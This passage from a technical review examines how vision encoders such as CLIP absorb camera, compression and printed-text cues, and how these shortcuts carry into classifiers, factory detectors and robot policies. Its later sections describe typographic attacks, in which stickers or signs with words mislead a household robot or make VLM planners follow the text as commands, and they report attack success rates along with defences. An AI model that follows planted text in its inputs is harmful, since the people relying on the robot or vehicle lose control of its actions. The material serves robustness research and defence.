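| Only the mug | 0.40 | 0.78 | Mug |
| Only the bowl | 0.64 | 0.60 | Bowl |

The second row corresponds to an ordinary robustness test, which changes all the test photos in the same way and so moves each one away from the right and wrong references together. In the real experiment, this lowered accuracy only slightly, as did assigning compression at random. Accuracy changed much more when compression was correlated with class. For one photo and a caption-trained ConvNeXt, four of the ten nearest neighbours belonged to the right class when all the photos had the same compression. That rose to eight when only the right class shared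 the test photo's compression, and fell to two when only the wrong classes did.

JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method hardly mattered. Caption-trained encoders were again the most sensitive, and encoders trained on images alone were the least sensitive. The conditions were extreme because the researchers built a separate reference set for every test photo. But the results show that a team can recompress all its test photos, see almost no loss in accuracy, and still have an encoder that makes errors when compression is correlated with the classes.

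### Why pretraining rewards the traces

A follow-up paper, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), traces this sensitivity to the pretraining data. Photos of the same subject tend to share camera settings and compression. In LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, photos of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. An encoder that detects the lens is therefore slightly better at predicting the caption, which training rewards.

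To measure how closely two sets of labels go together, the researchers used *Cramér's V*:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 / n}{\min(r-1,\; c-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}$$

Here n is the number of photos, r is the number of subject labels, and c is the number of camera or compression labels. O is how many photos have a given combination of labels, and E is how many would have it if the labels were unrelated. V runs from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for a perfect association. In the warehouse example, phones took 4,750 of the 5,000 photos of damaged parcels and 250 of the 5,000 photos of intact ones. E is 2,500 for each of the four combinations, so χ² = 4 × 2,250²/2,500 = 8,100 and V = √0.81 = 0.9.

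The association between JPEG settings and subject (V) was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger version, with about 21,000. Four types of network were more sensitive to traces when pretrained on the larger version. This is weak evidence by itself because both values are small, chance alone pushes V above 0 when there are many classes, and the training recipes differed slightly.

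The controlled experiments are more convincing. Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They recompressed every training photo, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, which made V roughly equal to p. When p was 0, probes could recover almost nothing about JPEG settings from a ResNet-50 trained on these photos, and less than from one trained on the original ImageNet. As p rose, probes identified the settings more accurately, and compression interfered more with recognition. Probes also became better at identifying resizing, camera make and aperture, which nobody had manipulated, so the network had apparently learned to use fine pixel detail in general. They found the same pattern with vision transformers, and when they tied image size, rather than compression, to class.

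Strong correlations lowered accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test photos but raised it on test photos compressed by the same rule as the training photos. The shortcut would therefore have looked like an improvement on a benchmark drawn from the same source as the training data.

The team took about 40 million LAION images that still carried camera-setting data and sorted their captions into 6,238 topics. They selected three sets of 6.4 million images in which the link between topic and camera settings was strong (V = 0.396), natural (0.255) or weak (0.166), and trained CLIP-type models on each. Models trained on the strong set were consistently the most easily distracted by camera type and the worst at recognising ImageNet classes. Those trained on the weak set recognised the classes best and tended to be the least distracted. Probes for camera settings gave less clear results, so the experiment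 supports the explanation mainly through its effect on recognition.

The strength of the traces varies with depth in the network. In a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, probe accuracy peaked after the third of five blocks and then fell, possibly because the later blocks discarded some of the information. When compression was strongly correlated with class, accuracy kept rising through the last block. If transformers behave similarly, models such as Qwen3-VL, which take vectors from several depths of the encoder, may receive traces that the final layers would have weakened.

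### Removing the traces

One remedy is to randomly blur the training photos, shift their colour and brightness slightly (colour jitter), and convert some to greyscale. This destroys much of the fine signal, so the network cannot rely on it. DINOv2's training includes all three alterations, which may explain why it is less sensitive than CLIP. When Ramos and colleagues trained CLIP models with and without them, the alterations greatly reduced what probes could recover about processing, but reduced camera information less consistently. Other factors must also affect sensitivity, because SigLIP reveals less about JPEG settings than other caption-trained encoders even though its training lacks such heavy alterations.

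Robot teams rarely pretrain their own encoder, so the second remedy of Stojnić and colleagues is more practical for them. It adds a linear layer f after a frozen encoder and trains it against a classifier h that tries to identify the JPEG setting. The layer starts by leaving embeddings unchanged. Training first improves h while f stays fixed, then holds h fixed and adjusts f to lower the loss

$$
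\begin{aligned}
L = {} & -\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{f(x_i)\cdot x_i}{\tau}\right) \\
& -\frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{\substack{i \neq j \\ m_i = m_j}} \log\!\left(1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)}{\tau}\right)\right) \\
& +\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(u \,\|\, h(f(x_i))\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

where x_i is one of N original embeddings, m_i is its JPEG setting, σ is the logistic function, τ is a fixed scale, and α, β and γ are weights. The first term keeps the new embedding close to the old one. The second pushes apart embeddings that share a JPEG setting. The third is smallest when h gives every setting the same probability (u), which means that it can only guess. The two steps alternate ten times. The method needs no camera records, because a team can create the labels by recompressing ordinary photos.

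The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. "Distraction" is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between when only the right class matches the test photo's processing and when only the wrong classes do. For cameras, it is the difference between the easier and harder versions of the matched-pair test.

| | Neither remedy | Altered photos | Correction layer | Both |
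|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting identified (%) | 37.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 24.7 |
| Camera make identified (%) | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| Distraction by JPEG | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

Each remedy lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point, and using both lowered it by 1.7 points. Neither removed the information completely, since JPEG settings and camera makes could still be identified more often than by guessing, which would be right 16.7% and 11.1% of the time. The correction layer was trained only on JPEG settings but also reduced distraction by resizing and camera type, so a team may not need to anticipate every kind of trace.

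The layer also reduced sensitivity in released encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, without lowering their ImageNet accuracy. On unusual images such as sketches and damaged photos, it often helped the most sensitive encoders but sometimes made DINOv2 worse. These tests used one embedding per image, whereas most VLAs use a vector for every patch, so it is unclear whether the layer would work in them.

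Removing these traces can make an encoder less useful for detecting AI-generated images. Frozen CLIP embeddings separate such images from real photos well, and Stojnić and colleagues suspected that sensitivity to fine pixel detail was part of the reason. They tested the ResNet-50 networks from the JPEG experiment as detectors. The network trained on the original ImageNet was right 57.3% of the time on average, not far above guessing, while those trained on data with strong correlations between compression and class did noticeably better. Encoders that robotics teams should avoid might therefore be useful for detecting generated images.

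### What happens when a robot's camera or codec changes

Robots often compress their camera images before a policy receives them, especially when the policy runs on a remote server. *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, compresses images as JPEGs at quality 95 by default. Lowering that setting to 75 to save bandwidth is the kind of change that probes can detect in an embedding.

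Direct tests on robot policies have used much heavier compression. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied JPEG compression to the camera images in the simulated LIBERO benchmark without retraining the policies. The table compares success rates on clean images with those at the strongest compression level, for tasks that involve picking out different objects and for long, multi-step tasks.

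| Policy | Objects, clean | Objects, compressed | Long tasks, clean | Long tasks, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.6% | 5.8% | 55.5% | 4.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% | 91.8% | 94.4% | 83.8% |
| π0.5 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 92.0% | 88.2% |

These results show that compression can affect a policy's behaviour, but not that the encoder is the cause. All three policies use SigLIP, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning recipe, has the same pair of encoders as the original, so the large difference between those two must come mostly from something else, such as the fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues suspect the projector between the encoder and the language model, where they saw features degrade substantially when the images were noisy. The experiment also lacked a comparison system without the encoder, which the three-part test of inheritance requires.

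Video compression has a similar effect. In *Kinematic Hypothesis Context*, Lu (2026) fed OpenVLA-OFT compressed video in simulation, again without retraining it. The success rate fell from 96.0% with uncompressed images to 88.5% at 9.5 kilobits per second for two cameras, an extremely low bitrate. At 6 kilobits per second it fell to 22.8%, but at that bitrate the software often repeated an old frame instead of sending a new one, so the policy lacked up-to-date information.

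On a real robot arm, Kim and colleagues replaced JPEGs of about 1.9 bits per pixel with images from their own codec, software that compresses and restores images. Performance remained competitive down to 0.15 bits per pixel. However, they had trained the codec to preserve the policy's actions, so the result is weak evidence of how the policy would perform with other codecs.

Other robustness studies focus on visible damage. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests blur and similar distortions separately from changes of camera viewpoint. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) covers electronic noise, dead pixels and dirt on the lens, and describes such corruptions as a largely unexplored problem for VLAs. None of these robot experiments tested a subtle trace that was correlated with the task, the condition that did the most harm in the encoder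 tests. It is therefore an inference that a new camera, a milder codec change or new resizing code can cause a robot to make mistakes, although a factory inspection model did fail after its resizing method changed.

The likely effect depends on the robot's training data. If all the images came from one camera and one codec, the trace never varied, so the policy may still respond to it as the network did before training, as in the yellow square experiments. A new camera then shifts every embedding in a direction along which the robot data never varied. The nearest-neighbour results suggest that a uniform shift often does little harm, though a policy that outputs precise movements may be more sensitive to it than a classifier that only has to choose the right label.

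Data from several sources carry a greater risk. Suppose one laboratory records drawer-opening with one type of camera, and another records cup-stacking with a different type. The camera trace then predicts the task, and a policy trained on both sets could use it to decide which movement to make. If the first laboratory later buys the second one's cameras, its robot may start making cup-stacking movements when it should open a drawer. Recording each task with both cameras would break the link between camera and task. Where that is impossible, re-encoding all the images with the same codec and resizing code would prevent later processing from adding new differences, but it may not erase the traces left by the original cameras and codecs.

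## X-rays, trucks and factory parts: images grouped for the wrong reason

A linear probe finds a camera or compression trace only if a researcher has thought to look for it. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) searched for unwanted features without specifying them in advance. They took pairs of images that an encoder places close together and traced which parts of the two images contributed to that similarity. This method requires no task or labels. Their preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), describes the experiments in detail.

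Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was reacting to small, unintended movements of its trainer. In machine learning, a *Clever Hans effect* occurs when a model reaches a correct answer through an irrelevant feature.

### Tracing a similarity back to pairs of regions

The method, BiLRP, comes from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, by Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020). It starts from the similarity of two images x and x′, measured as the dot product of their embeddings:

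$$y(x, x') = \sum_m e_m(x)\, e_m(x')$$

BiLRP takes each number e_m in the first image's embedding and traces it back to the pixels with an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts at the last layer and divides each unit's value among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each of them contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the image. The result, r_i^m(x), is the part of e_m that came from region i. After doing the same for the second image, BiLRP multiplies the parts and adds up the products over the whole embedding:

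$$R_{ij} = \sum_m r_i^m(x)\, r_j^m(x')$$

R_ij is the amount that region i of the first image and region j of the second jointly contributed to the similarity.

Suppose an X-ray has only two features, text in the corner (t) and a shadow on the lung (s), and the encoder outputs the embedding (4t + s, s). Two X-rays that both have text and a shadow (t = s = 1) each get the embedding (5, 1), so their similarity is 5 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 26. The text contributes (4, 0) to each embedding, and the shadow contributes (1, 1). Multiplying these contributions in the same way gives 4 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 16 for text with text, 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 for shadow with shadow, and 4 for each of the two mixed pairs. Most of the similarity, 16 of the 26, therefore comes from the text alone.

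This matters for a diagnosis because, in the example, a healthy lung with text is closer to the two X-rays than a lung with the shadow but no text. The healthy lung has the embedding (4, 0) and a similarity of 20 to either X-ray, while the lung with the shadow has the embedding (1, 1) and a similarity of only 6.

Eberle and colleagues proved that the contributions add up to the similarity in networks that use a common type of unit (ReLU) and have no constant terms. Most real networks have constant terms, so the sum may be slightly off. For display, the software combines pixels into patches and draws lines between the pairs of patches that contributed most. Someone still has to judge whether the lines connect the right things. Like any attribution, the result also depends on the rule for dividing up each value, so it is more convincing when an intervention confirms it.

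### Chest X-rays with text in the corner

PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to build a COVID-19 detector of the kind a hospital might have built early in the pandemic, when positive X-rays were scarce. They combined 2,597 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken by 2015 and therefore negative, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of them positive. They trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings of these X-rays.

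The classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative images, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but it marked 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images (40%) as positive, and its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%. The problem was hard to see in the overall score because 45 of the 70 negative test images came from the NIH. With only 25 negative GitHub images, the true error rate on such images could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

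The team had already found a likely cause by applying BiLRP to pairs of COVID-positive X-rays. The similarity came mainly from text-like annotations on both images, not from the lungs. LRP showed that the finished classifier also relied on annotations. Those that counted as evidence against COVID were consistently in the upper right corner, where the NIH images have theirs. The negative GitHub images have different annotations, and the classifier often labeled these images positive.

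The X-ray experiment meets two of the three conditions in the test of inheritance, because both the encoder and the classifier respond to the text. BIFOLD, the researchers' institute, says in its summary *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited this sensitivity to text from CLIP. But the preprint reports no COVID classifier built on a different encoder, and the team did not erase the annotations to see whether the diagnoses changed.

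The combined dataset could have caused the same problem with almost any encoder. Every positive image came from GitHub and most of the negatives came from the NIH, so any feature that reveals the source also predicts the diagnosis. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an experiment by Haynes and colleagues in which some COVID classifiers did just as well when the lungs were covered. Those models had been pretrained on ImageNet rather than on captioned images. PubMedCLIP probably made it easier to learn a shortcut that was already in the data.

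### Trucks with logos and fish with anglers

In their experiments on everyday photos, Kauffmann and colleagues compared four ResNet-50 encoders: the original CLIP, one trained on ImageNet's class labels, and two trained on images alone, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The last two learn by matching altered crops of the same photo, much as DINOv2 does. The team trained two linear classifiers on each encoder, one to distinguish ImageNet's 8 types of truck and the other its 16 types of fish.

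BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two photos of garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the lower left corner of both, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the truck. In photos of a person holding a fish, all three encoders matched the images by the person and hardly responded to the fish. CLIP focused on the face, and the other two on the body. Only the encoder trained on class labels focused on the fish.

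The team tested the effect of the logo by pasting a similar one onto all 400 truck photos in the test set. For the fish, they tested the classifiers separately on photos with and without people, and reweighted the photos with people so that no type of fish dominated.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish, people in photo | Fish, no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
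| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained on class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The logo caused 18 extra errors with CLIP and at most a few with the other encoders. On the photos with logos, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were other types of truck labelled "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. This case passes the three-part test. The classifier learned the link between logos and garbage trucks from ImageNet's photos, but only CLIP's text feature was strong enough for the link to matter.

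The fish results are less clear. SimCLR's accuracy fell on photos with people, but it was just as low on photos without them, so people cannot explain the whole drop. Barlow Twins is the better example because it did 5.5 points worse on photos with people than on those without. The errors also fit the explanation. With SimCLR and Barlow Twins, more than 70% of the errors put a fish into one of the six classes that people most often pose with, such as coho salmon and sturgeon, compared with 55.4% for the encoder trained on class labels.

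### A factory inspector that missed defects in better images

The third case is anomaly detection, in which a model learns from flawless products and flags anything that looks different. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector called D2Neighbors on photos of bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. It compares a new photo with the flawless ones pixel by pixel, and its anomaly score is roughly the squared distance to the nearest of them. Because D2Neighbors does not use a pretrained encoder, its failure was not inherited, but the failure still shows how a hidden dependence on image processing can cause errors.

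An LRP analysis attributed each anomaly score to individual pixels and to spatial frequencies, which range from broad shapes to fine detail. Most of the response to real defects was at medium frequencies, but a substantial part of the score came from fine detail unrelated to defects, such as wood grain and individual bristles.

The team then changed how the software shrank the photos to 224 × 224 pixels. The original method, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies some pixels and drops the rest, which leaves a lot of noise. The replacement blends neighbouring pixels and gives a smoother, more faithful image. After this change, the share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%.

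This happens because the noise had been adding to every score. Suppose the detector flags any bottle that scores above 10, and a scratched bottle gets 6 for the scratch and 5 for noise. Its total is 11, so the detector flags it. If smoother resizing cuts the noise to 1, the total falls to 7 and the bottle passes, although the scratch is just as visible.

PatchCore, a more advanced detector, does use a pretrained encoder. It takes vectors for patches of the image from the middle layers of a frozen WideResNet50, a convolutional network, and compares them with stored vectors from flawless products. The new resizing method lowered its average F1 score, which reflects both missed defects and false alarms (1 is perfect), from 0.92 to 0.85. D2Neighbors fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Most of PatchCore's loss came from toothbrushes, where its score fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Its score fell by no more than 0.04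 on any other product. The researchers suspect that the encoder responds strongly to the regular pattern of the bristles, and that a single bent bristle no longer registers once the image is smoother.

PatchCore also fails the three-part test. D2Neighbors has no encoder and lost more accuracy, so the change in resizing method would have caused trouble even without an encoder, and the team did not try PatchCore with a different one. Adding a blur filter in front of each detector before training solved most of the problem. With the new resizing method, the filter raised PatchCore's score from 0.85 to 0.96 and D2Neighbors' from 0.80 to 0.93.

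*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found Clever Hans effects in every anomaly detector it studied, at least in some cases. The later preprint presents its findings as the first to show that these effects are widespread in unsupervised learning (learning without task labels), which is not quite right for anomaly detectors.

### Removing the text-sensitive feature maps

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP inside the encoder. Each filter in a convolutional network produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that records where in the image the filter responded. The team chose an early layer and removed the feature maps that responded most strongly to text, which left later layers with less information about text.

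| Feature maps removed | Trucks | Trucks with logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps almost eliminated the effect of the logo without reducing accuracy on the original photos. Removing 20 made the classifier worse on both sets, presumably because some of those maps also carried information about trucks. A team that applies the method therefore needs a test like the pasted logo to decide when to stop removing maps.

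A repair to the encoder carries over to every system built on it, so teams don't have to fix a separate classifier for each new task. But it also removes the feature from systems that need it. An encoder that cannot read works for a truck classifier, but not for a robot that has to tell salt from sugar by the label. The preprint does not report the repair for PubMedCLIP, so it is unknown whether it would have reduced the false positives.

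Most robot models use vision transformers, which have no feature maps of this kind in their later layers, but there is some evidence that similar repairs work in transformers. Pahde and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, found and reduced the influence of data artefacts in several types of medical models, including vision transformers. However, their method targets faults caused by artefacts in the data, not specifically those an encoder brings from pretraining.

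### Is the training method or the data to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come mainly from the training method rather than the data. They argue that encoders trained in different ways used different features of the same photos. Crops of a fishing photo usually include the person in the middle, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match the crops without encoding the fish. CLIP has to match images with captions, and printed words and faces often help with that.

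The comparison cannot separate the two causes because the encoders also learned from different images. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from ImageNet, where far fewer photos contain text.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, removed this difference by training CLIP and DINOv2-type encoders on the same 2 billion web images. They connected each encoder to a language model and asked questions about charts, documents and other images with text. With 2 billion parameters each, the CLIP system scored 36.1% and the image-only DINOv2-type system scored 26.8%, so the training method does matter. But the image-only system scored 40.4% when its encoder learned from just the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents, repeated to make up the same total. The change of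 data more than made up for the lack of captions. These scores measure the ability to read, which is not a fault in itself, although a system must be able to read before it can rely too much on text.

The opposite experiment keeps the training method and changes the data. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) examined almost 2 billion image-caption pairs from LAION and found text in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% if near matches count. They then trained CLIP-type ResNet-50 models on 3 million pairs each. A model trained on random pairs recognised 20.4% of ImageNet photos. Text in the images did little harm by itself, since a model trained only on images with text, but with captions that repeated none of it, still recognised 19.3%. When the captions contained only words printed in the image, accuracy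 fell to 1.2%.

Lin and colleagues also trained a CLIP model on 100 million image-caption pairs whose images had no detected text. They measured the average similarity between single words and pictures of those words on a plain background. It was 0.163 for their model, 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION. Their model had much less training data and recognised 52.6% of ImageNet photos, compared with 63.3% for CLIP, so part of the difference may come from weaker training overall.

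These experiments suggest that neither the training method nor the data explains the results by itself. Training an encoder to match images with captions rewards it for reading because web captions often repeat the words in the image. Similarly, correlations between camera settings and subject matter reward an encoder for detecting the camera. The claim that the method matters more than the data is too strong, at least for text. It is more convincing for the fish photos with people in them, because the encoder trained on class labels also learned from ImageNet but still focused on the fish.

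Training only on images does not reliably prevent sensitivity to text either. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) pasted about 1,500 words onto photos and compared the resulting embeddings. In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of country names had their capital among the ten nearest words, compared with 55% for a CLIP model and none for the largest DINOv2. DINOv3 was trained on images without captions, mostly from public Instagram posts. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that text within those images taught it which words belong together, but they could not confirm this. They also did not test whether the pasted words change the behavior of a system built on these models, so a team that chooses DINOv3 to avoid CLIP's sensitivity to text would have to test that itself.

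## Printed words that make a household robot pick up the wrong object

If a robot reacts to printed words the way a truck classifier can react to logos, it may fetch the wrong object as well as mislabel it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) simulated a household robot that used a frozen CLIP to recognise the object it had to fetch. When they put a sticker with the object's name in the house, the robot often picked up the sticker instead.

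### Why matching captions teaches an encoder to read

Web captions often repeat words printed in the image, so an encoder that can read can match images to captions more easily. If a training batch contains five photos of similar-looking shop fronts and one caption is "the bakery on Mill Street", the word "bakery" above a door is the best clue to which photo belongs to the caption, and an encoder that can use it gets a lower loss.

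As a result, a photo of an object and a photo of its written name both end up near the same caption. This rarely raises the training loss, because printed labels in web images usually match the objects they're attached to, but it becomes a problem when a label and its object don't match.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) first described this weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and named its deliberate use a *typographic attack*. They found single units in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written form. One responds to piggy banks and to dollar signs, and OpenAI reported that dollar signs on a photo of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder described another example, in which CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

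A small difference in similarity can change the answer. Suppose the apple's embedding has a similarity of 0.24 to "an apple" and 0.28 to "an iPod". If the learned scale t is 100, the odds in favour of "an iPod" are e^(100 × 0.04) = e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so CLIP gives "an iPod" a probability of 98%.

### How common the weakness is

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photos for *SCAM*, each showing an everyday object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The photos cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Across 99 models, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points compared with copies of the photos in which the team had painted over it.

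The drop varied widely between models. The accuracy of a large CLIP model from OpenAI fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model usually chose based on the word rather than the object. The accuracy of 13 models trained on relatively few images changed by less than two points, but they were right only 73% to 91% of the time even without the writing, and they had probably never learned to recognize written words. Without these 13, the average drop would be about 30 points.

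One architecture scored between 68% and 92% on the photos with writing, depending on which of ten datasets it was trained on. It scored 88.7% when trained on an unfiltered web collection, but 71.2% when trained only on the image-caption pairs from that collection that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches. Accuracy without the writing was about 98% in both cases. An encoder may therefore acquire CLIP's sensitivity to text from data that CLIP selected, even if the two share no weights.

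### From a sticker to a grasp

Iranmanesh and Liu worked in Habitat, a simulator of furnished homes, with the ready-trained agent from HomeRobot, a benchmark for fetching objects. In each episode, the robot has to find an object, pick it up, carry it to a given place and put it down. The sticker lay closer to the robot's starting point than the real object did. Suppose the robot's task is to fetch a cup:

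1. **Crop.** A detector called DETIC draws a box around each thing in the camera image, including the sticker, and the software cuts out the contents of each box.
2. **Score.** CLIP computes the similarity between each crop and the request. In trial episodes without stickers, the requested objects scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25, so Iranmanesh and Liu set a threshold of 0.28. If the highest-scoring crop exceeds the threshold, CLIP's label replaces the detector's. A crop of the word "cup" can exceed it too.
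3. **Map.** The software uses the depth camera to work out where the crop is, and stores the label "cup" there in a three-dimensional map made of 5-centimetre cubes.
4. **Plan.** A simple program looks up the cup's position in the map, and a path planner drives the robot there. Neither checks the label again.
5. **Grasp.** The program issues a pick command for whatever the map lists as the cup.

The map stores the robot's labels, so a brief mistake lasts. In several episodes, the robot mislabelled the sticker, explored elsewhere for some seconds, and came back to pick it up. The sticker was in view again by then, but the robot relied on the stored label.

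The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%). In 37 of these, it took the sticker. In the other three, it took a knife, because the sticker was partly hidden behind the knife and appeared in the background of the knife's crop. The simulator does not model contact between gripper and object and lets the robot pick up anything close enough, but a real gripper might well fail to lift a flat sticker. The three knife cases are therefore the most worrying for a real home.

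### How Iranmanesh and Liu chose the 59 episodes

Without any sticker, the robot failed in most of the benchmark's 1,199 episodes. It never found the object in 860, failed to pick it up in 159, failed to reach the destination in 121, and failed only at putting the object down in 49. It completed the whole task in 10. Iranmanesh and Liu kept only the last two groups, so that they could attribute a wrong pick to the sticker rather than to the robot's usual errors. The sticker worked in 33 of the 49 and 7 of the 10.

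Leaving out the 860 episodes is reasonable, but leaving out the 121 is less so. In those 121, the robot had already picked up the object, and the study defines a successful attack as picking up the wrong object. Iranmanesh and Liu left them out because they wanted to show complete deliveries. Including them would have tripled the sample to 180.

Iranmanesh and Liu call 67.8% an exact figure, because they tested every episode that met their criterion. But anyone who wants to know the rate in similar episodes elsewhere has to treat the 59 as a sample. With n episodes and a success rate p, the 95% (Wilson) confidence interval is

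$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For p = 40/59 and n = 59, this gives 0.667 ± 0.116, or about 55% to 78%. For the ten fully successful episodes alone, the interval runs from 40% to 89%. The formula treats the episodes as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if several share a room or a target object.

### The modified robot

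The main objection to the study is that Iranmanesh and Liu built the weakness into the robot themselves. The original HomeRobot agent labels objects with DETIC alone, which they state is not susceptible to misleading text. They added CLIP and let it overrule DETIC.

They defend the change by arguing that many robots use CLIP or similar encoders to recognise objects, but none was suitable for the experiment. The alternatives could only navigate, were closed to outsiders or did not run in simulation. They also report that stickers misled EmbCLIP, a navigation agent that other researchers had built around CLIP, but they give no success rate.

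This defence is fairly convincing for robots with separate modules. OK-Robot, for example, uses CLIP to choose which entry in its map matches a request, so a written word could plausibly mislead it in the same way. But the 67.8% rate depends on the threshold, the sticker's position and the rule that CLIP overrules the detector, so it does not apply to other robots.

The objection also points to a gap in the test of inheritance. CLIP has the fault, and the robot built on it shows the fault, but the paper reports no runs of the original robot with stickers. That robot would be an ideal comparison because it differs only in lacking CLIP. The paper also reports no runs with blank stickers, which would have separated the effect of the word from that of an unfamiliar white rectangle.

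### Signs that give commands

Written words can also affect drones and vehicles whose planner is a large VLM, because the model may follow the text on a sign as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates of up to 72.8% for simulated drone landings, 81.8% for driving and 95.5% for tracking objects from the air, and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle.

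For robots that sort objects, *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026) reports lower rates over 5,670 trials: 27.0% with GPT-4o as the planner, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A planner can recognise every object correctly and still follow the wrong text, so these rates do not measure encoder faults alone.

### Switching off the attention heads that carry text

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that works inside the encoder and needs no retraining. CLIP's vision transformers have an extra vector, the *class token*, which gathers information from the image patches and supplies the embedding that CLIP compares with captions. The researchers pasted wrong class names onto photos and fitted linear probes to the class token at every layer. Probes for the object improved gradually with depth, while those for the pasted word did poorly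 in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% accuracy at the end.

The team then looked for the attention heads that bring the word into the class token. They scored each head by the share of its attention to the image that falls on patches with text. If 0.3 of a head's attention goes to patches with text, 0.2 to other patches and 0.5 to the class token itself, its score for that photo is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

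The software tests the heads one at a time, starting with the highest score. It sets the head's contribution to the class token to zero and measures accuracy again. If accuracy improves on photos with pasted words, it leaves the head switched off. It stops when accuracy on ordinary photos would fall by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no gain. Hufe and colleagues also checked the selected heads by turning their attention to the patches up and down. The pasted word's influence rose and fell with that attention, which shows that these heads carry the text rather than merely react to it.

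The table gives results for five sizes of OpenCLIP. The photo columns show accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, and the last column shows accuracy at recognising printed words from a short list.

| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary photos, no defence | Pasted words, no defence | Pasted words, Dyslexify | Pasted words, blurred | Reading, before and after Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
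| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
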